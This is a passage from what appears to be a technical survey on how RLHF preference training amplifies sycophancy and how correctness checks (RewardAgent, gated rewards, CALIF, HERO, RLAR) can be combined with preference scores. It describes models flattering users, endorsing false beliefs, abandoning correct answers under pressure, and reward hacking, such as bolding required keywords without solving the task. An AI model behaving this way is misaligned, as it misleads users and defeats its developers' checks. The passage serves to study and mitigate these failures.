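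$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

The trained policy thus agrees at the rate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A\,e^{tr}]/Z$. Subtracting the starting rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]$, gives an exact expression for the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\ e^{t\,r}\big)}{Z}$$

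The covariance is positive when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger values of $e^{tr}$ than its correcting ones. Agreement rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, the same change can also take this form:

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the starting model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model agrees half the time. It is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, so training has little sycophancy to amplify.

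Under weak optimisation, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1 + tr$, and the change is approximately $t\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$. The quantity $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0]$$

The gap comes from the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer in such pairs:

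$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, $\Delta$ equals $B$. This is because the difference between two fitted scores then equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, and averaging those differences over mixed pairs gives the mean reward gap.

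Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time in every mixed pair. Agreeing answers then score higher by the log-odds, $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5 points. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30 percent of the time, training has the following effect.

| Tilt strength | Multiplier for agreeing answers, relative to correcting ones | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
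| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |

At a tilt strength of 4, the policy endorses the false belief more often than raters prefer that endorsement. At the same strength, a starting model that agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach 7 percent. Singhal and colleagues used a drift penalty of 0.04, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 25, and at that strength the ideal policy would agree nearly every time.

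The gap isn't always positive when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the formula averages log-odds. If agreeing answers win 60 percent of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time against an outstanding tenth, raters choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the policy slightly less sycophantic.

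Strong optimisation can also turn a decrease in agreement into an increase. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 95 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 5 percent, which are exceptionally charming, score 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average score. Their share starts at 30 percent and falls to 24 percent at a tilt strength of 1. At a tilt strength of 2, it rises to 55 percent because the few charming answers now have most of the probability. Best-of-N behaves similarly, since a larger N favours the highest-scoring answers more strongly.

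Real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the error. If all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ and the preference model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\Delta \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 20 and 80 percent and the average error is 4 points, a bias of 0.5 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.25.

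### How common the reward gap is

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions released by Sharma and colleagues and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores of the two sets.

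Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model. Corrections scored higher for the other prompts.

The gap also predicted how optimisation would affect agreement. As N grew in best-of-N sampling, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. The answers in this test came from a different model than those used to measure the gap, which makes the prediction more impressive. Across all the prompts, a model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning training than before it.

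One weakness is that the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct when generating the 128 answers. The theorem concerns the answers a starting model would write without such instructions, and the gap may differ for those. The share of prompts with a positive gap also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a developer can't use it alone to predict whether training will raise sycophancy overall.

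Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's preference model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or give wrong answers that users had suggested. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that one reason raters might favour agreement is that a rater who wrote the prompt may share the mistaken belief in it and choose the answer that confirms it. They predict that preference models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than those trained on the choices of independent raters. Nobody has yet tested this prediction using the same prompts and answers for both groups. Chatbot Arena's large margin on invalid moral claims is consistent with the prediction, since its users vote on answers to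 their own prompts.

### A penalty that needs to know the truth

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They consider every policy that endorses the user's false belief no more often than the starting model does. Among these, exactly one is closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

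$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the user's belief is false}], \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the user's belief is false and 0 otherwise. In the example with a 0.5-point gap, the penalty is 0.5 at every tilt strength. It cancels the gap and returns the rate of agreement to 30 percent, but it does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already had.

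The indicator matters because penalizing all agreement would do harm where the user is right. Suppose the starting model agrees with a true belief 70 percent of the time, and the reward treats agreement and disagreement equally. At a tilt strength of 4, a penalty of 0.5 on all agreement would cut that rate to 24 percent. To avoid this, the developer must know which beliefs are false. The penalty therefore adds a correctness check to the preference score, though the check applies to the user's claim and not to the model's answer.

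A developer would also need a program or model that detects agreement, which is difficult because users often only hint at what they believe. A policy trained against an unreliable detector might learn to endorse false beliefs in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They tested neither version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

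### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The company changed the model's system prompt that Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more serious behaviour than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

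According to the second account, OpenAI trains with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

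This is plausible because changing the weights of two combined signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a false belief scores 0.5 points below correcting it on the primary signal, but 1 point above on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, agreement scores 0.2 points below correction overall. If it has 60 percent, agreement scores 0.1 points above. With a tilt strength of 4, a model that starts out agreeing 30 percent of the time ends up agreeing 16 percent of the time under the first weighting and 39 percent under the second.

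Thumbs data also differ from the comparisons that most preference models learn from. Chandna and colleagues stress that standard RLHF relies on hired annotators, whose feedback differs in important ways from users' feedback. Annotators follow instructions and usually compare two answers, while a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is reacting to a single reply in their own conversation, perhaps about a belief or plan they care about.

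OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The new model's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation among its release tests and decided to launch based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. The episode is good evidence that user approval can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused it.

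### Sycophancy before preference training

The strongest objection to blaming preference models is that sycophancy appears before they are involved. Developers usually take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before any training on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different points in training.

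Researchers used multiple-choice questions and measured how much a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the model's probabilities. Counting changed answers would not measure the size of this shift, because a model changes its answer only if the shift is at least as large as its original answer's lead. Suppose one model's answer leads by 1 on the log-odds scale and a suggestion shifts it by 2, while another's leads by 6 and the suggestion shifts it by 3. Only the first model changes its answer, although the suggestion shifted the second model more.

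Every base model already shifted towards answers suggested in the prompt. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Ten pairs of suggestions were compared in each model family on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the same suggestion in the pair had the stronger effect on both the base model and its final version. Some of this influence had nothing to do with trust, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor recommending it.

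Later training multiplied the typical lead of models' chosen answers over the alternatives by 2 to 20. Suggestions in the prompt therefore changed their answers less often, even when they shifted that lead by as much as before.

The result was different in conversations where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, except on one dataset whose questions had only two options. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even after the researchers matched questions by how certain the models were. On the questions where they had been least certain, the released models gave up more than half of their correct answers.

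In Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published each training stage, the tendency to give way was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, another open family, the tendency grew at every stage. Models could therefore start giving way without preference training, and whether preference training strengthened or weakened the tendency depended on the training recipe.

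Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion with free-form answers. They tested whether three open models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered users who asked for personal advice or spared their feelings. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores, in percent, at each stage.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
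|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

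Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised it much more on opinions and personal advice.

The two studies disagree about how base models respond to pressure. Yao and colleagues found that they mostly held firm, while Yang and colleagues found that they gave way far more than later versions did. Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument and measured the probability of each option, whereas Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. Base models often write incoherent replies in such conversations, which makes their scores less reliable. Both teams still found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way.

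Preferences may have shaped the earlier stages of training too. Yang and colleagues note that much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from leading companies' models, which had already been through preference training. An open model could learn sycophancy by imitating those models' answers, before its own preference training. They could not measure this influence because the companies do not publish their training data.

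They also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a pattern of internal activity they had linked to sycophancy. This should have made the models agree more, yet Tülu 3's score fell on two of the three tests. Either the pattern misses something important or other differences between the answers outweighed the difference in sycophancy.

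Both studies are limited as evidence about RLHF because the preference stages they could isolate used DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward model, and the main experiments covered models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one pair of models, Shapira and colleagues did find more sycophancy after reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Some agreement comes from sources other than human preferences and example answers, such as an automated judge's criteria or details in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an automated judge whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down the same values. Across 14 finished models, placing a description of the user just before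 the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

Preference training is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and in the open models it is probably not the main one. It shifts the rate of agreement produced by earlier stages in the direction of the reward gap, which for some prompts favours the user's error. Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and they note that a preference model that strongly penalised it should have trained it away.

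In the earlier example, the model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30 percent of the time, and training leaves that rate unchanged if agreement and correction receive equal reward. If raters instead recognised the error often enough to choose the correction 63 percent of the time, the same training at a tilt strength of 4 would reduce the rate to 5 percent.

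## The case for adding correctness checks to the preference score

Raters can teach a preference model to penalise agreement with a false belief when they recognise the belief as false, but no team of raters knows the answer to everything users ask. Supporters of combined rewards therefore want developers to measure correctness separately and add the result to the preference score. They argue that a preference model measures how much people like an answer, which is different from whether the answer is correct.

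Peng and colleagues built a reward system on this argument in February 2025. Rule-based rewards had already worked well in fields such as mathematics and safety, they noted, but were hard to extend to general conversation. Preference models can score any conversation but often miss errors. The team kept the preference score as a base and added verifiers' scores to it:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

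Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Each $a_i$ is one verifier's score, with weight $w_i$, and the set $A_x$ contains only the verifiers that suit prompt $x$. A request for a poem might need no verifiers, so its reward would depend only on the preference score.

A correctness check can outweigh a moderate bias in the preference score. In the earlier sycophancy example, raters' liking for agreement gave agreeing answers a lead of about 0.5 points, and training at a tilt strength of 4 raised agreement with a false belief from 30 to 76 percent. Suppose the developer keeps the same raters and data but adds a fact check, with a weight of 1, that passes every correction and fails every agreeing answer. Agreeing answers now trail by about 0.5 points, and the same training lowers agreement to about 5 percent.

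This depends on the check being accurate. If it misjudged a random quarter of the answers of each kind, agreement would still rise, to about 53 percent, because training would make the agreeing answers that the check wrongly passed more likely.

### How RewardAgent scores an answer

RewardAgent, a system by Peng and colleagues, takes its preference score from ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The rest of the system uses general-purpose language models, with GPT-4o mini in the main version and small open models in a cheaper one.

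The language model first acts as a router, using the user's prompt and a short description of each verifier to choose which verifiers to run. A prompt needs the constraint check if it sets requirements such as length, keywords or format, and the factuality check if an answer is likely to contain claims about the world. Skipping unnecessary checks saves money and keeps their mistakes out of the reward. The question about moons needs both checks because it requires a factual answer in fewer than 50 words.

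Earlier factuality checkers split an answer into claims and looked up every one. RewardAgent saves searches by checking only where two answers differ, as in the earlier example of Jupiter and Saturn. It gathers evidence on those differences, from Google or from the language model's stored knowledge, and scores each answer against it. It can't catch an error that both answers share, and it may also miss smaller errors, since it is instructed to look for only the most significant differences.

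To check constraints, the language model writes a short script to test each explicit requirement. If a script crashes, the model receives the error message and revises the code. The constraint score is the share of requirements that the answer meets. If a prompt asks for a warm tone, the preference model assesses the tone, because a script can't easily test it.

RewardAgent then adds the scores, giving each a weight of 1. Peng and colleagues suggest that the weights could vary with the prompt but leave that to later work.

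### What the checks added

The team tested RewardAgent on three sets of answer pairs. They used the chat questions from RM-Bench, whose Hard setting pairs a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and the knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another test of judges. For the third set, they wrote 444 prompts with several constraints each and paired an answer that met them all with one that did not. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system chose the better answer.

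| System | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBench | One broken constraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent, stored knowledge | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| RewardAgent, Google search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

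RewardAgent's largest gain was on RM-Bench Hard, where style misleads most. It did much better there than either the preference model or the language model it was built from. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons at length before it judges, came within 4 points of RewardAgent overall without separate checks, and did better on JudgeBench.

The verifiers' gains came from isolating the disputed fact and running code, not from adding a second model's opinion. When the team replaced each verifier with a single prompt telling GPT-4o mini to score the answer directly, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1 to 55.4 percent, almost exactly what ArmoRM scores alone. Replacing only the constraint verifier lowered accuracy on the constraint pairs from 75.5 to 60.4 percent.

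Some of the remaining errors came from routing, the step that chooses which checks to run. When Peng and colleagues chose the right verifier for each benchmark by hand, the GPT-4o mini version improved by 2 to 4 points. The open-model version improved from 66.4 to 79.5 percent on RM-Bench and from 52.9 to 73.1 percent on JudgeBench, which put it ahead of the GPT-4o mini version on both. The open-model version's factuality check was good enough, but its small model often chose the wrong checks.

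Preference models have improved since. Skywork-Reward-V2, released later in 2025, does well on RM-Bench Hard with no separate check at scoring time. It is much weaker on precise instructions, so the constraint verifier probably still adds more than the factuality verifier.

Better rankings should also lead to better selection. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 answers per prompt to trivia questions and to two tests of instruction following. Choosing the best answer with RewardAgent gave better results than choosing it with ArmoRM, even when the answers came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o mini that checked them.

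They then used DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on its own answers to 20,000 prompts, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest rewards for each prompt. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. IFEval and CELLO test instruction following, and MT-Bench measures general quality on a ten-point scale.

| Reward that picked the pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
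|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

Training Zephyr with the preference model alone made it worse at trivia. Adding correctness checks prevented this loss without lowering general quality. The model ended only half a point above its starting score on TriviaQA, so the checks seem to have preserved its knowledge more than they added to it.

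The advantage was less consistent when the training pairs came from answers written by other models. RewardAgent still led on TriviaQA, 55.1 to 52.5, but ArmoRM did slightly better on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench.

### Checking facts from memory

By default, RewardAgent's factuality check relies on evidence that GPT-4o mini generates from its stored knowledge, so it amounts to asking a second model a narrower question rather than consulting an independent source. Adding Google search, which should have strengthened the check, lowered overall accuracy from 72.5 to 70.3 percent, mostly because of a drop on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text.

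The benchmark may also favour stored knowledge over search. GPT-4o generated RM-Bench's chat answers, and the smaller model GPT-4o mini probably stored many of the same facts. Search should matter more for facts that change. A model with stored knowledge from early 2023 could confidently confirm the outdated claim that Jupiter has the most moons.

The tests also involved little optimisation pressure. Peng and colleagues considered reinforcement learning too resource-intensive, so they used DPO on pairs that RewardAgent had scored in advance. The policy therefore never went through a long series of updates in which it could drift towards answers that the verifiers wrongly pass. Best-of-32 sampling also applies little pressure, with a divergence of only 2.5 by Gao and colleagues' formula. No test measured how often the policy agreed with a user who stated a false belief. RewardAgent is clearly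 better than ArmoRM at ranking pairs, but these experiments can't establish that it resists sustained reward hacking or reduces sycophancy.

### Four rules for combining the signals

RewardAgent adds its preference and correctness scores together, but developers also combine the two in other ways. A gate counts the preference score only if the answer passes a check. Ranking within groups places every passing answer above every failing one and uses the preference score to order the answers inside each group. Routing by task uses one kind of reward for each prompt, for example, a checker for a mathematics problem or a preference model for a request for advice.

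Suppose the user who asked about moons also wanted no bullet points. Answer A (Jupiter, 120 words, no bullet points) meets one of the two constraints, and Answer B (Saturn, 10 words) meets both. The preference scores are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the fact scores are 0 and 1, and the constraint scores are 0.5 and 1. The sums are 1.4 for A and 2.6 for B, so the correct answer gets the higher total.

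If the preference scores are 9 and 6 instead, the sums are 9.5 and 8, and the wrong answer, A, wins. In both cases the checks give B 1.5 more points than A, which outweighs a preference lead of 0.3 points but not one of 3. The larger lead might mean that raters overwhelmingly prefer A, or only that the model scores answers out of ten.

Setting every weight to 1 doesn't make the signals equally important when their scales differ. Peng and colleagues describe RewardAgent's factuality score as running from 0 to 1, but they prompt the language model to score from 1 to 10. On the 1-to-10 scale, one point of factuality would count as much as the difference between meeting every constraint and meeting none.

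A mistaken check also affects the rules differently. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the fact check wrongly fails Saturn.

| Rule | Fact check correct | Fact check wrongly fails B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, preference scores 0.9 and 0.6 | A 1.4, B 2.6 | A 1.4, B 1.6 |
| Sum, preference scores 9 and 6 | A 9.5, B 8 | A 9.5, B 7 |
| Gate (the first sum if the fact check passes, otherwise 0) | A 0, B 2.6 | A 0, B 0 |
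| Ranking by preference within passed and failed groups | B above A | A above B |
| Routing to the fact check alone | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

With small preference scores, the sum still picks B after the error, because B also did better on the constraints. The gate gives both answers zero, so best-of-N would choose at random and the pair would provide no training signal. Ranking within groups does worse because both answers are now in the failed group, where the more appealing one, A, comes first. If the check also made the opposite mistake and passed Jupiter, all the rules would choose A.

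Gates and rankings are therefore risky when a check often fails correct answers, but they prevent an answer's appeal from compensating for a failed check. If the scores are added instead, a policy that fails the fact check can make up the lost points by writing more appealing answers, and strong optimisation will push it to do so if the preference score has room to rise.

### Gates that keep answers useful

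In the moons example, the checks correct the preference score, but the main reason for keeping that score is that it can also correct the checks. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained language models with scripts that tested constraints such as length and required words. One prompt was a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, with added requirements for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, including "interview" five times. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold without working on the problem.

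To discourage this, the team added a preference score $S$ to the constraint score $V$ through a gate:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. An answer that meets no constraints gains nothing from a high preference score, while one that meets some constraints loses half a point if its preference score is low. Because the preference score can only add 1 or subtract 0.5, its scale no longer matters.

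The table compares versions of Tülu 3 8B. IFEval's constraints also appeared in training, but IFBench's 58 constraints are new. (Peng and colleagues also used the name IFBench for an unrelated set of constraint pairs.) In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges general answer quality.

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
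| Constraint checks with gated preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The gate restored most of the lost quality, but the model kept less than half of its improvement on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one pair of bonuses, so other settings might give a better compromise.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training with constraint checks alone raised average compliance on IFBench from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, but answer quality, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. In all three matched pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models, the version trained with verifiable rewards met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version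 trained only with DPO.

A stronger drift penalty did not solve the problem. In the smallest model, training with a penalty large enough to restore the original quality raised compliance only from 22.2 to 23.0 percent.

Yoon and colleagues then compared two ways of protecting quality. In one, an answer earned a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and a language-model judge gave it an above-average score. The other method, CALIF, measures how likely the starting model would be to write the answer if the user had made the same request without the constraints, so it needs no judge. An answer that ignores the request would be very unlikely.

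CALIF sets a likelihood range for each prompt using two answers from the starting model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer earns the bonus if its likelihood falls within that range. An answer more likely than the unconstrained one earns nothing, because very predictable text is often repetitive. When the team rewarded higher likelihood without this upper limit, the smallest model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, became repetitive, and fell in quality from 4.0 to 1.9.

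Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised compliance to 34.6 percent and kept quality at 4.6. The table compares CALIF with a 30-billion-parameter judge in two of these set-ups.

| Model and source of the bonus | Constraints met (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.8 | 5.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judge | 26.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judge | 41.0 | 5.3 |

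The judge's small lead in quality comes partly from the final evaluation using the same instructions as the judge's reward. CALIF's results suggest that the signal added to constraint checks doesn't have to come from human preferences. For this purpose, it only has to detect when an answer neglects the request. CALIF's signal would help less with the moons question, where a starting model that shares the user's mistake would assign "Jupiter" a high probability.

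### Ranking within passed and failed answers

A pass-or-fail reward has another weakness in reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer fails or every answer passes, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

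Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a reward model to separate such answers. Their method, HERO, splits the group into answers that pass and fail a rule-based mathematics checker. Within each part it rescales the reward model's scores to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and then sets

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the answer failed} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the answer passed} \end{cases}$$

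With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, answers that fail the check score between −0.05 and 0.05 and answers that pass score between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failed answer always scores below a passed one. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems whose answers are easy to check. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over four ordinary mathematics tests and, separately, on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check by rule. For the weighted sum, the table shows the best result from three weightings.

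| Reward | Ordinary tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Ranking within groups | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Ranking, with extra weight on varied prompts | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum barely improved on the checker alone, so how the signals were combined mattered more than using both. If the sum used raw reward-model scores, which rose above 40 in some of the team's runs, the checker's 0 or 1 would have had little effect on the total. Ranking helped less with OctoThinker, a weaker starting model. With that model, HERO gained 2.5 points on the ordinary tests but scored 28.4 percent on HardVerify-Math, against 31.6 percent for the checker alone.

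Tao and colleagues also trained a policy on the reward model alone, using problems that the checker could not reliably mark. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150. The same reward model caused no collapse on problems with easily checked answers.

HERO is weaker evidence for Peng and colleagues' argument than its results suggest, because its reward model estimates correctness rather than human taste. Its developers trained the model on solutions to checkable mathematics problems, so HERO combines a strict test of correctness with a softer one. This helps explain why ranking the failed answers gave more benefit than ranking the passed ones. On problems with awkward answer formats, the strict checker recognised only 68 percent of correct solutions, and the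 reward model could give some of the rest higher scores.

The same design could backfire with an ordinary preference model. When every answer in a group fails, HERO's rewards are the reward model's scores shrunk to a narrow range. The standard GRPO formula divides by the spread, which undoes the shrinking, so the policy gets the same update as it would from the reward model alone. If all the sampled answers to the moons question said Jupiter, training would favour the most appealing one, even though it is wrong.

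### Routing each prompt to its own reward

Peng and colleagues left open whether a combined reward would hold up in reinforcement learning. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, used reinforcement learning to test a successor. For each prompt, a language model picks one reward from a growing library instead of adding scores. If nothing suitable is available, it downloads a specialised reward model from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, or writes a new checking program.

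The team trained two models for 80 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table shows average scores over all the tests. The preference model is Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored very well on RM-Bench.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Preference model only | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
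| Rewards that researchers chose for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR did best on both models, although its lead over GPT-5 was under 2 points. It used 24 million paid model tokens, compared with 120 million for GPT-5, and a quarter of the computing time. Policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote answers about 30 percent longer than those trained partly on rules.

Much of the gap between RLAR and the preference model comes from one formatting rule. Prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, required the final answer after four hash marks, while those for a harder set required it in a box. Qwen3-8B policies trained on any of three learned reward models put every answer in a box. They scored zero on GSM8K while improving on the harder set, so the zeros evidently came from the wrong format rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The reward models failed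 to enforce a requirement that a checking program enforces exactly. Qwen's gain with RLAR, from 32 to 94 percent on GSM8K, probably also comes largely from learning the format.

Feng and colleagues compared choosing one reward model per question with averaging several. On 400 questions from RewardBench 2, the best single model was right 87.2 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of the two best models gave 87.4 percent, but averaging 50 gave only 51.5 percent, because the larger group includes weak models and those that use a wider range of scores dominate the average. When GPT-5.1 chose a model for each question, accuracy reached 90.4 percent, close to the 93.5 percent that perfect choices would have achieved.

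RLAR's training was short, and its tests did not cover sycophancy. Llama's score fell slightly, from 69.0 to 67.0, on open-ended conversation, where RLAR relied on preference models.

### Combined rewards in released models

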